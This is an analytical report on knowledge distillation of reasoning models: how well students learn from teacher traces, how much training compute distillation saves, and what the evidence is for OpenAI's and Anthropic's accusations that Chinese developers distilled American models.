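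The team then made the model think for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised the AIME score to 56.7%, a gain of two problems out of 30. They presented this as reproducing o1's ability to do better when it thinks for longer. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) found that most of the apparent effect came from cutting the model off early, which made it do worse. Models trained with RL, by contrast, learn to use extra thinking time to exceed their earlier best. So s1 picked up much of its teacher's skill at solving problems, but there is little sign that it learned to use extra thinking time in this way.

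A week later the team replaced Gemini's traces with R1's, keeping the same 1,000 questions. On AIME 2025, an exam held after the release of Qwen2.5, the student's score without forced thinking rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. DeepSeek's own 32B student, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 49.6%. However, a small exam can overstate a model's ability, and DeepSeek's student was still slightly ahead on GPQA.

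Fine-tuning on a small dataset seems to work only when the student is already strong. Bespoke Labs, a company that makes training data, used 17,000 examples from R1 to fine-tune both a 32B and a 7B model. In a comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues, the 32B model scored 63.3% on AIME 2024, against 26.7% for Qwen2.5's ordinary 32B chat version. In tests by Guha and colleagues, the 7B model scored 14.3%, slightly below the 15.0% of the ordinary 7B chat version. The two teams' test methods differ, but that is unlikely to explain why the 32B model gained 37 points and the 7B model gained none.

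A 7B model can still learn a great deal from enough examples. Guha and colleagues trained one on 1.2 million examples, and its AIME 2024 score reached 69.0%. Its average over 12 benchmarks rose from 24.0% to 55.3%. DeepSeek's 7B student averaged 42.9% on the same tests. Two models that other groups made by applying RL to it averaged 52.9% and 51.6%, so at this size better teaching data raised the average at least as much as a round of RL.

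Guha and colleagues report a lead of 20.5 points over DeepSeek's student on GPQA, but the size of that lead is doubtful. They measured the student at 33.2%, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. If DeepSeek's figure is right, the lead is less than five points.

### Which examples work

The two projects also tested how to choose examples. Muennighoff and colleagues started with 59,000 questions. They removed those with formatting problems and those that either of two Qwen models could solve, then picked a thousand from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long traces. Training on these gave 50.0% on AIME, compared with 36.7% for a thousand examples chosen at random. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, but took 394 hours of chip time instead of seven. The AIME differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of using all the data runs from 13 points worse to 20 points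 better. On MATH-500, which has many more problems, random selection scored only 2.4 points lower.

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments, most of them with 31,600 examples and the same 7B student, changing one step of the process at a time. The source of the questions mattered most. The student's average score differed by 17 points between the best and worst sources of programming questions. Mixing in more sources lowered the average, from 41.3% with the best two to 36.4% with the best sixteen. Selecting questions that another model rated as difficult, or answered at length, added four to six points over choosing at random.

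The correctness of the teacher's answers mattered much less. Guha and colleagues tried several ways of filtering out bad answers, and none was clearly better than keeping everything. In the original s1 dataset, a grading model judged only 53.6% of the answers to be correct. A student can apparently still learn how to approach a hard problem from a trace that ends in a wrong answer.

Asking the teacher the same question 16 times worked about as well as finding new questions. So a firm that wants to distill a reasoning model needs a moderate number of hard questions and enough money to have a teacher answer them repeatedly, rather than a large stock of problems with known solutions.

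### Why the strongest model may not be the best teacher

Guha and colleagues used R1 as the teacher for most of their experiments, then compared it with two others. R1 outperforms the first, Alibaba's smaller reasoning model QwQ-32B, on most of the tests they used, including by 8 points on GPQA and 23 on a set of Indian university entrance problems. But QwQ's students did better. A student trained on QwQ's mathematics examples averaged 44.2% across all subjects and 71.6% on mathematics, compared with 41.6% and 64.8% for one trained on R1's. A student that learned programming from the third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored only 0.5% on the code benchmarks, compared with 29.5% for QwQ's student.

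The s1 team saw something similar. R1's traces worked better than Gemini's, as expected from the two teachers' own scores, but traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 worked less well than R1's. The team didn't publish figures for Claude.

There are at least two plausible explanations. One is that a strong teacher's reasoning may be too hard for the student to learn from, perhaps because it skips steps that a small model needs to see. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) cites research in which a strong teacher's reasoning was too hard for the student. Another is that QwQ's traces may be closer to what the student would have written, since both models come from Alibaba's Qwen line. The OpenThoughts experiments used only one student model, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

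Restricting access to the best models would therefore hold back small students less than one might expect, since a somewhat weaker teacher may work just as well. This may not hold for a firm trying to build a near-frontier model, because the 7B student was far behind both QwQ and R1 and had plenty to learn from either. A student that could already solve most of the problems QwQ can would presumably need a stronger teacher.

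### Learning from the student's own attempts

In plain fine-tuning, the student trains only on text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own text, including its own mistakes. One early error in a long answer can lead to a situation that none of its training examples covered. On-policy distillation tries to fix this by having the student write its own answers during training and giving it feedback from the teacher.

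Anyone with the teacher's weights can use its probabilities to guide the student on the student's own answers, but a paying customer has only the teacher's text. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the customer's problem as extracting useful guidance from the teacher's answers and then applying it to different answers, written by the current version of the student.

One solution, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), adds a second model as a critic. The critic learns to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and RL then trains the student to get higher scores from the critic. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, say that GAD improves on plain fine-tuning. But they also found that the critic can succeed in training without distinguishing the student's better answers from its worse ones, because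 it only has to recognize that the teacher wrote neither. In about 15% of cases, it scored all eight of the student's answers so similarly that the student could learn little from them. Their correction cut this to under 2%, and they report consistent improvements over GAD with several teachers and students.

In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) record the student's answers once, before any training. After a short round of ordinary fine-tuning, they train the student to prefer the teacher's answer to its own old one. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and four students of 3 to 14 billion parameters, SODA matched or beat the best existing methods in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster than GAD. Chen and colleagues say a student trained this way also reasons better than one given only ordinary fine-tuning, but their headline numbers compare SODA with GAD, so they don't show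 the size of that advantage.

These results are weaker evidence of capability than exam scores. In both studies other language models graded the answers, and Cui and colleagues also asked people which answers they preferred. Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that both GPT-4 and human raters overrated students that merely sounded like their teacher. A student trained until a critic can't distinguish it from the teacher could well be overrated in the same way.

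*Bridged Self-Distillation for On-Policy Learning* (2026) gives the teacher's reasoning trace to a second copy of the student, which then scores the first copy's attempt token by token. This gives a customer with access only to the teacher's text the kind of detailed feedback that normally requires the teacher's probabilities. Because the probabilities come from the student, the feedback is limited by how well the student can interpret the trace.

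On-policy methods should matter most for agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and using other software. The simplest way to distill an agent is to record the teacher's actions and train the student to copy them. But if the student runs a wrong command at the second step, it may face files and error messages that never appeared in the teacher's recording. According to the survey of agent distillation, this is why methods are moving toward feedback on the student's own sequence of actions. Measuring how much that feedback adds over plain copying requires experiments on agents, because the R1, s1 and OpenThoughts results come from self-contained questions.

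On-policy methods may also reduce the savings from distillation, because the student has to generate its own attempts, as it does in RL.

### What the student already knew

The benchmarks in these experiments are narrow. DeepSeek's 1.5B student beat GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but did much worse on GPQA and solved about half as many code problems. The OpenThoughts student more than doubled its average score, but its score on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects, fell from 12.7% to 10.2%. These results are consistent with the 2023 finding. A student can learn to work through problems from reasoning traces, but the traces help much less when the student lacks the necessary knowledge.

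The AIME results are also noisy, so a difference of a few points between two students means very little. One problem is worth more than three percentage points, and Muennighoff and colleagues list DeepSeek's 32B student at 72.6% on AIME 2024 in one table and 58.3% in another.

It is unclear how much of the student's ability was there before distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's pre-training data already included a lot of reasoning, and that their 1,000 examples only "activated" it. The experiment with 17,000 examples fits this explanation, since the same examples greatly improved a 32B model but did not improve a 7B one. DeepSeek's RL experiment also fits, since the 32B base model reached 47.0% on AIME without R1's traces.

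Some of that reasoning may have come from other models' answers on the web, like those in V3's pre-training data. To test this possibility, DeepSeek repeated its RL experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1, so its training data couldn't have included o1-style traces. RL raised that model to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's fine-tuned version. The gain therefore didn't depend on o1-style traces, though ordinary chatbot text may still have helped.

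Where Qwen2.5's ability came from matters for measuring what distillation saves, though it hardly matters to a firm that downloads the model for free. If the base model had already learned from earlier teachers, the improvement from 1,000 examples would overstate what a small amount of teaching can do. The comparison would also leave out the earlier teachers' contribution, because the model "without distillation" would already have had some.

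## How much training compute distillation saves

How much computing power distillation saves depends on how much the developer would have needed to reach the same test score without a teacher model, so a higher score alone doesn't measure the saving. The compute saving factor divides the amount needed without a teacher by the amount the distilled model used.

Epoch AI's *The limited benefit of recycling foundation models* (2023) used almost the same ratio for companies that reuse their own older models, and called the compute needed from scratch "adjusted compute". Researchers can fairly easily estimate the compute used to train a distilled model with the 6PD formula. But developers hardly ever train a second model without a teacher to measure how much compute that would take, so researchers have to infer it from the scores of other models.

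### A worked example

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models are convenient for this because the company trained the different sizes on the same amount of text, about 18 trillion tokens. Their training compute is therefore proportional to their size. DeepSeek's 7B student, which learned from R1's reasoning traces, scored 49.1% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. For the ordinary chat versions of Qwen2.5, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, list scores of 36.4% at 7B, 45.5% at 14B and 49.5% at 32B. So it takes roughly a 32B model to match the 7B student:

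Undistilled: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Distilled: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The factor is about 4.6. The fine-tuning on R1's examples adds less than a thousandth to the second figure.

The same method gives a very different answer for mathematics. The 7B student scored 92.8% on MATH-500, far above any of the ordinary Qwen2.5 models. The 14B version scored 83.4% and the 32B version 84.6%, so more than doubling the compute gained only 1.2 points. If gains continued at that rate, an undistilled model would have to be nearly 300 times the size of the 32B one to match the student, which would put the compute saving at a factor of about 1,300. That estimate is not believable, because it extends a nearly flat trend far beyond the data.

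Even the GPQA figure is probably too high. The ordinary chat models don't write long reasoning traces, so the figure includes the whole benefit of learning to reason, some of which a firm could get from RL. When DeepSeek applied RL to the 32B model without R1's examples, the model scored 55.0% on GPQA. If RL added even four points to the 14B model, that model would match the distilled 7B student, and the factor would fall to about two, not counting the compute used for RL. Part of the 7B student's result on MATH-500 also comes from its starting model, a version of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained further on mathematics.

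### What goes into the total

Published factors also differ because researchers count different things. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), at the computer maker Lenovo, found that creating a distilled 8B model was over 2,000 times more compute-efficient than training its ordinary counterpart. A ratio that large is possible only if the distilled model's own pre-training is left out. Pre-training an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1,750 times the 4.1 × 10²⁰ or so needed to fine-tune it on a dataset the size of DeepSeek's. Leaving out pre-training is reasonable for a firm that downloads an open-weight model for free, but the resulting ratio doesn't apply to a firm that has to train its own.

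Yang and colleagues ran a more careful comparison on Qwen3-8B. They started from a checkpoint already trained on a teacher's outputs and trained it further in two ways, separately, using only mathematics and programming problems. RL took 17,920 GPU hours and raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6%. On-policy distillation, in which the student wrote the answers and learned to match a larger Qwen3 model's probabilities, took 1,800 GPU hours and raised the score to 74.4%. The distilled model also scored higher than the RL model on every other test they list, including GPQA.

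This is strong evidence of a tenfold saving, but only in one stage of training. Alibaba had already pre-trained the model on 36 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If each GPU performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak, the RL used about 2.6 × 10²² operations and the distillation used a tenth of that. Distillation therefore reduced total training compute by a little over 1%.

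The 1% figure understates the compute saved by distillation, because the RL version never reached the distilled version's score. To match that score, a firm without a teacher would have needed a better RL recipe, a lot more RL or a larger model. The experiment also relied on the teacher's probabilities, so a customer who sees only the teacher's text couldn't have repeated it exactly.

### Epoch AI's estimate

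The best-known estimate of the savings for broad capability comes from Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up. It starts with the Qwen models that DeepSeek trained by distillation. These needed several times less pre-training compute than undistilled models with the same scores on GPQA, and several orders of magnitude less on MATH.

The essay cites the size of that difference as a reason not to rely on individual benchmarks. It therefore examines how much compute distillation saves if the student has to keep about 95% of the original performance across many subjects. There is much less evidence on this, and Epoch AI calls that evidence "shoddy".

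Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, outperformed the best open models of its size on multiple benchmarks while training on one-sixth as many tokens, according to Epoch AI. Its developers used several techniques besides distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

The developers claim a little less. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) say that their 32B reasoning model is "narrowing the gap" to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In their results, the improved version, Olmo 3.1, beats Qwen3-32B on seven of 16 benchmarks. It scores 78.1% to Qwen3-32B's 70.9% on AIME 2025, but 57.5% to 67.3% on GPQA. The controlled experiments showed a similar pattern, with student models gaining more in mathematics than in subjects that require a lot of knowledge.

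Both models have about 32 billion parameters, and both use all of them for every token. A sixfold saving in tokens is therefore also a sixfold saving in pre-training compute. But there are several reasons not to attribute it all to distillation:

- Olmo 3 is about seven months newer. Three estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* imply that the compute needed for a given performance halves every six to eight months. At the slower rate, seven months of ordinary progress would account for a factor of 1.8, leaving about 3.3. Some of that ordinary progress may itself come from distillation, so this correction could be too large.
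- Extra tokens bring diminishing returns. Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, when the usual rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of compute is about 20. At that point, a large difference in tokens may correspond to a small difference in ability.
- Qwen3 had teachers as well. Alibaba used older Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of its pre-training data, and an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to write examples for fine-tuning. A model with no teacher at all might have needed even more compute, so six isn't a strict upper limit.

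Olmo 3 also provides some evidence about the limits of imitation. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the 32B model on about 2.25 million prompts, with many of the answers written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Further fine-tuning on reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B made the model worse, and they concluded that it was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation. The traces were still somewhat useful when they paired each with a worse answer from a tiny Qwen model and trained Olmo to prefer the better one.

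Epoch AI's other evidence is OpenAI's "mini" models. Judging by their speed, they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch AI acknowledges that this comparison favors the mini models, which do quite a bit worse on some benchmarks. Another limitation is that the saving is in parameters, whereas Olmo's is in tokens, and it isn't clear how to convert a guess about OpenAI's parameters into training compute.

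From this evidence, Epoch AI "weakly" guesses that distillation reduces the training compute needed by several-fold, but less than tenfold. If so, a firm with a tenth of the leaders' compute would narrow the gap without closing it. With a fourfold reduction, for example, a tenfold gap would shrink to 2.5-fold.

### Limits on the estimate

An Epoch AI essay lists four caveats. Small students lose ability, and a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher would probably not keep the same broad capabilities. Distilled models may do better on popular benchmarks than in general use. Leading companies could keep their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. And reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale RL, which a teacher can't do for the student.

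The essay also wrongly states, in a footnote, that DeepSeek trained its Qwen students on R1's full probabilities. DeepSeek's own account describes ordinary fine-tuning on generated text, as does Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), a July article on a site where developers share open models. Anyone who can get a teacher's reasoning traces can therefore get the savings on GPQA and MATH without the teacher's weights.

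A more serious problem is that the tenfold gap is in total spending on compute, while the several-fold saving is in training a particular model. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that final training runs took up a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it studied, including MiniMax and Zhipu AI. Most of the rest goes to experiments.

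Suppose a company uses 30% of its research compute for final runs. If distillation cuts the compute for those runs to a quarter and changes nothing else, the company's total falls by only 22.5%, or about 1.3-fold. Distillation might also reduce the number of experiments, since a company that follows a leader has fewer things to try, but the evidence is inconclusive. MiniMax uses a larger share of its compute for final runs than one would expect of a company doing all its own exploration, while Z.ai doesn't.

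The relevant compute total depends on what is being counted. A legal threshold applies to the compute used to train one model, so the full factor of four would help a developer stay below it. An estimate of who can afford to develop such a model should also include the compute used for experiments, and distillation reduces that total by less than a factor of four.

### The tenfold figure

Pistillo and Villalobos, who proposed lowering legal thresholds for distilled models, assumed that distillation could cut compute by a factor of up to about ten. Their evidence mixes comparisons of model size, compute and training steps. TinyBERT is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, the early language model BERT, while DistilBERT is only 40% smaller than BERT. Orca used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA used a fiftieth of the compute of its teacher, a 7B Llama model. In reinforcement learning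 experiments they cite, agents that learned from an existing agent needed about a tenth of the steps to match one trained from scratch.

They infer from these examples that if a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher, a developer needs about a tenth as much compute to get the teacher's capabilities. This inference has two problems.

Training compute depends on the number of tokens as well as parameters. Suppose a teacher has 70 billion parameters and its student has 7 billion. If both train on 15 trillion tokens, the student uses a tenth of the teacher's compute. But developers often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. If this student trained on 45 trillion tokens, it would use three tenths of the teacher's compute.

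The second problem is choosing which model to compare the student with. The teacher is the right choice only if the student matches it and the teacher needed all the compute it used. A student usually does a bit worse. If the 7B student performs like an undistilled 14B model trained on the same number of tokens, distillation has halved the training compute, however large the teacher was. Comparing Orca with ChatGPT has the same weakness, since experiments from that period showed that a student could easily seem closer to ChatGPT than it was.

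The paper makes one relevant comparison. It plots the performance of distilled and undistilled models against training compute, using data from a 2023 study called MiniLLM. In the plot's best result, distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. The study predates reasoning models, so it may understate what a student model can gain from reasoning traces today.

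Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings, and they ask for better ones. A tenfold saving is possible for some skills, but that figure is far too low for mathematics tests. As a single figure for general capability, it is at the upper end of what the evidence supports.

### When the teacher already exists

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, designed their experiments to find out when distillation saves compute. The team, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They used logit distillation during pre-training, so the student learned the teacher's probabilities for every token of ordinary text. They measured the student's error in predicting new text, which they could forecast to within about 1% using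 a formula of this form:

student's error = teacher's error + G × (A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ)ᵞ

N is the student's number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are constants fitted to the experiments. As the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, the part in brackets shrinks and the student's error approaches the teacher's. G depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved by itself. A better teacher lowers the first term but raises G, because its predictions are harder to imitate. Beyond some point the increase in G outweighs the drop in the first term, and improving the teacher makes the student worse.

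The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's error. A small teacher trained for a long time is as useful as a large one with the same error, and takes less compute to run.

The total compute has up to three parts. Using the approximation of two operations per parameter for each token the teacher reads, it is:

6 × N × D (training the student) + 2 × Nₜ × D (running the teacher) + 6 × Nₜ × Dₜ (training the teacher)

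Nₜ is the teacher's parameter count and Dₜ is its number of training tokens. Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with ordinary training under four assumptions about which parts of the teacher's compute to count.

| Situation | Running the teacher | Training the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has already stored the teacher's outputs | Not counted | Not counted |
| The teacher exists, but the developer must run it | Counted | Not counted |
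| The developer trains a teacher and reuses its stored outputs for many students | Not counted | Counted |
| The developer trains a teacher for one student | Counted | Counted |

When total compute included training the teacher, ordinary training always produced a better model than distillation for the same total. This makes sense, since otherwise a developer could beat direct training on a text by first training another model on similar text and copying it. When the teacher already existed, distillation was more efficient until there was enough text and compute for ordinary training to catch up. Larger students took more compute to reach that point.

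A firm that buys outputs is in the second row. It pays for running the teacher, plus any margin the supplier adds, and none of the teacher's training compute counts as its own. In the example of the 32B student and the teacher with 1 trillion active parameters, the student's total was 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations and the teacher's training took 1.2 × 10²⁶. Even if the student matched its teacher perfectly, the factor would be slightly below one if the total included the teacher's training. The same student could have a factor of several if only its developer's compute is counted.

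Running the teacher can still take a lot of compute. If that firm wanted the teacher's probabilities for all 15 trillion tokens of the student's pre-training text, the teacher would use 3 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times as many as training the student. Generating 100 billion tokens of answers would take 2 × 10²³ operations. This is a good reason to use a very large teacher for fine-tuning rather than for all of pre-training.

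The study suggests that a teacher helps most when a developer is short of text or compute for the size of model it wants. But it doesn't show by what factor distillation would cut a near-frontier firm's training compute. Its models were small, and it measured prediction error on English web pages rather than ability to solve hard problems. It also didn't test training on generated text, the only kind of distillation most customers can buy.

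### Whether the leaders gain as much

A saving helps followers catch up only if they gain more from it than the leaders do. Epoch AI makes this the main condition in its essay, and it applies to better algorithms as much as to distillation. If everyone's training becomes three times more efficient, a tenfold gap in compute has the same effect as before. More generally:

remaining gap = original gap × leader's saving factor ÷ follower's saving factor

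Leading developers also distil their own models. Distillation was originally used to make a small model from a large one, and this is still common. Google did it for Gemma 3. Hugging Face's overview describes a newer practice that can also improve a company's best model. The developer trains several copies of a model with RL, each on a different subject, then distils them all into one. DeepSeek did this for DeepSeek-V4, and Nvidia used more than ten specialist teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers are usually the same size as the student, so a company can use the method even if nobody has a stronger model. The company also has access to the teachers' full probabilities, which a rival buying text doesn't get.

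There is still a good reason to expect followers to gain more. The 2023 Epoch AI report modelled a company that trains a bigger model every year, using last year's as a teacher:

adjusted compute = this year's compute + α × last year's adjusted compute

Here α is the share of the old model's compute that the new one can reuse, between 0 and 1. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year, the benefit levels off at about 1.3-fold even with perfect reuse, because the old models used too little compute to add much.

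By the same arithmetic, a follower can gain much more than a leader, because its teacher can be a model that took more compute than its own. If the teacher took ten times the follower's compute and α is 0.3, the follower's adjusted compute is 1 + 0.3 × 10, or four times its real compute. With a leader's factor of 1.3, a tenfold gap would shrink to about 3.3. The value of α is an assumption, and the formula can't hold without limit, since copying a teacher doesn't normally take a student far beyond it. Specialist teachers could also raise the leader's factor above 1.3.

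Distillation's advantage depends on access to a strong teacher model, which the follower can't use until the leader releases it. If the leader sells only last year's model, the follower learns from that one while the leader trains the next, and the follower's own training run takes months more. Distillation can therefore bring a follower close to the leaders' released models, but doesn't give it a way to overtake the leaders.

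Distillation can bring a fixed level of capability within reach of more developers even if the leaders save just as much compute. If it saves everyone a factor of three, the gap between leaders and followers stays the same, but a model that once took 10²⁵ operations now takes 3.3 × 10²⁴. That matters to a government worried about what a model at that level can do.

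## What DeepSeek and other firms are accused of

American companies and officials say that several Chinese developers have been getting strong models' outputs for distillation without permission since at least late 2024. They usually treat three separate claims as one: that a firm sent an American model a very large number of requests, that this broke the supplier's terms, and that the firm's own models are good because of it.

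Of these claims, the one about capability has the weakest support. A supplier can see the requests that reach its servers and knows what its terms forbid, but it can't see what a customer does with the answers. Yet the capability claim matters most to a count based on compute. If DeepSeek queried American models but learned little from them, its low training compute has some other explanation, and other firms might achieve the same without a teacher model.

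The accusers all describe much the same means of access, in which firms hid their identity behind false accounts and resellers.

### OpenAI's first suspicions

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out in January 2025, according to a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had obtained data without authorisation. David Sacks, the White House's "AI czar", told Fox News in 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, though he also credited the company with "squeezing more juice" out of older chips. The Bloomberg story doesn't describe Sacks's evidence or give any result from the investigation.

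The suspicion was reasonable, because DeepSeek had come close to o1 with much less compute, by Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to question how DeepSeek had caught up so quickly, since DeepSeek was giving its model away. DeepSeek couldn't simply have bought o1's reasoning traces, because OpenAI kept them secret. It could have bought o1's final answers or answers from older models such as GPT-4o, but both contain much less of the reasoning.

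### DeepSeek's reply in Nature

DeepSeek gave a detailed reply in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the company wrote that V3's base model may have learned from other models indirectly, because the web pages used to pre-train it contained OpenAI answers. It also wrote that the model had seen many reasoning traces in the large amount of mathematics and code in the data. It denied only intentional use, writing that it "did not intentionally include" text from OpenAI's models in the "cooldown", the last part of pre-training, when developers often use their best data.

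For the later stages, DeepSeek names only its own models as sources of training examples. R1-Zero, the version trained by RL alone, wrote the first few thousand reasoning examples, and human annotators and V3 made them easier to read. A partly trained version of R1 then answered a large set of questions several times each, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers, about 600,000 in all. About 200,000 more examples cover writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. DeepSeek took some of these from the data it had used to fine-tune V3.

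The company was more direct with the journal's reviewers, telling them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called this rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure it was true, but that other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested DeepSeek's method was good enough without OpenAI's examples.

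Tunstall's argument is good, and DeepSeek's own experiments support it. RL alone made the V3 base model far better at mathematics, and it also worked on a smaller model that predated o1. These results show that DeepSeek didn't need OpenAI's traces, but not that it used none. Reviewers couldn't check because DeepSeek has not published its training data.

The denial also covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models used to train R1. It leaves out the 200,000 general examples, models from Anthropic or Google, and anything DeepSeek has trained since. The narrow scope isn't suspicious in itself, since press reports had accused the company of copying OpenAI and the reviewers were assessing a paper about R1. But later evidence about other models wouldn't necessarily contradict what DeepSeek told Nature.

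DeepSeek could also have trained on more model-written text than it knew about. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes the company as saying it licenses proprietary datasets from outside suppliers. A supplier could have used a chatbot to write some of that data without telling DeepSeek. There is no evidence this happened, but a developer's statement about its intentions can't rule it out.

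The web pages may have helped R1 more than DeepSeek suggests. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that RL works when the right answer is already among a model's likelier guesses, perhaps its top 15. Training then makes it the top guess. V3's base model already guessed well, and OpenAI's answers on the web may be part of the reason. If so, R1 could have benefited from OpenAI's models even if DeepSeek is telling the truth. DeepSeek wouldn't have needed an OpenAI account to get this help, and any other developer that crawls the web can get it too.

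### OpenAI's memo to Congress

OpenAI made a more specific accusation on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House of Representatives' Select Committee on China. Bloomberg, which reviewed the memo, reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models to train the next generation of R1. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had tried to get around its restrictions while hiding the source of their requests, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. It described distillation as a persistent problem, tied mostly to China and occasionally to Russia.

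OpenAI could observe the accounts and the disguised requests, but it had to infer that the requests were for training a new model. Without the disguise, automated collection would be weak evidence, since most business customers use software to query a model. Bloomberg's account of the memo doesn't include the number of accounts or requests, so a reader can't tell whether this was a few curious engineers or a large operation. Because the memo is about R1's successor, it adds little to the case that the original R1 was trained on OpenAI's outputs.

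OpenAI had an interest in how Congress saw the matter, because it charges for its best models while DeepSeek doesn't charge a subscription. The memo also arrived during an argument about chips, a few weeks after President Trump had moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. But OpenAI was also admitting that its defences had failed, which companies don't usually volunteer. John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chair, treated the original accusation as settled, saying Chinese companies would go on exploiting American models "just like when they ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

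### Anthropic's figures

Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accuses three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Firm | Exchanges | What the requests concentrated on | Anthropic's grounds for naming the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to particular researchers |
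| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision | Metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that fitted the firm's public product plans |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four fifths of the total. DeepSeek, the best known of the three firms, accounts for less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't give dates for the DeepSeek requests, so outsiders can't connect them to a particular DeepSeek model.

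The evidence that these firms had access to Claude is fairly strong. Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in each attribution and that, in some cases, other AI companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Metadata that points to named employees is much better evidence than a Chinese internet address. But Anthropic published its conclusions without the underlying records, so the public can't check them. It had good reasons to withhold the records, which would expose individuals and show future offenders how it caught these ones. It says it has shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, who may be able to check some of its work.

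The account total is harder to interpret than the exchange total. Anthropic doesn't divide the 24,000 accounts by firm, except to say that Moonshot used hundreds. It also describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. If that reseller's accounts are among the 24,000, most of the total could come from one business with many clients.

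Anthropic's evidence about why the firms used Claude varies by firm. Ordinary uses of a rival's model, such as comparing it with one's own or getting help with code, could explain some of MiniMax's traffic, which concentrated on coding. They are a poor explanation for DeepSeek's requests, which included having Claude grade answers against set criteria. A developer could use such grades as the score in RL, and so learn from a teacher model without copying its text. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and Communist Party leaders, which Anthropic thinks was probably to train DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects.

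The case against MiniMax most closely connects access to Claude with training. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was preparing. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Engineers using Claude for daily work might also have switched that quickly, but over 13 million exchanges aimed at a few skills in the months before a launch look much more like an effort to collect training data.

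Whether this broke the rules is the easiest question in Anthropic's case, because the company doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Any use of Claude by DeepSeek would have broken its rules. A supplier's restrictions on what customers do with the outputs are a separate matter, and they would still apply to a firm that was allowed to buy them.

Anthropic has less support for its claim that the rapid progress of these labs depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It could see Claude's responses, but not which ones the labs kept, how they used them or how much their models improved. Anthropic also gives no total in tokens, and an exchange could be a single sentence or a long reasoning trace.

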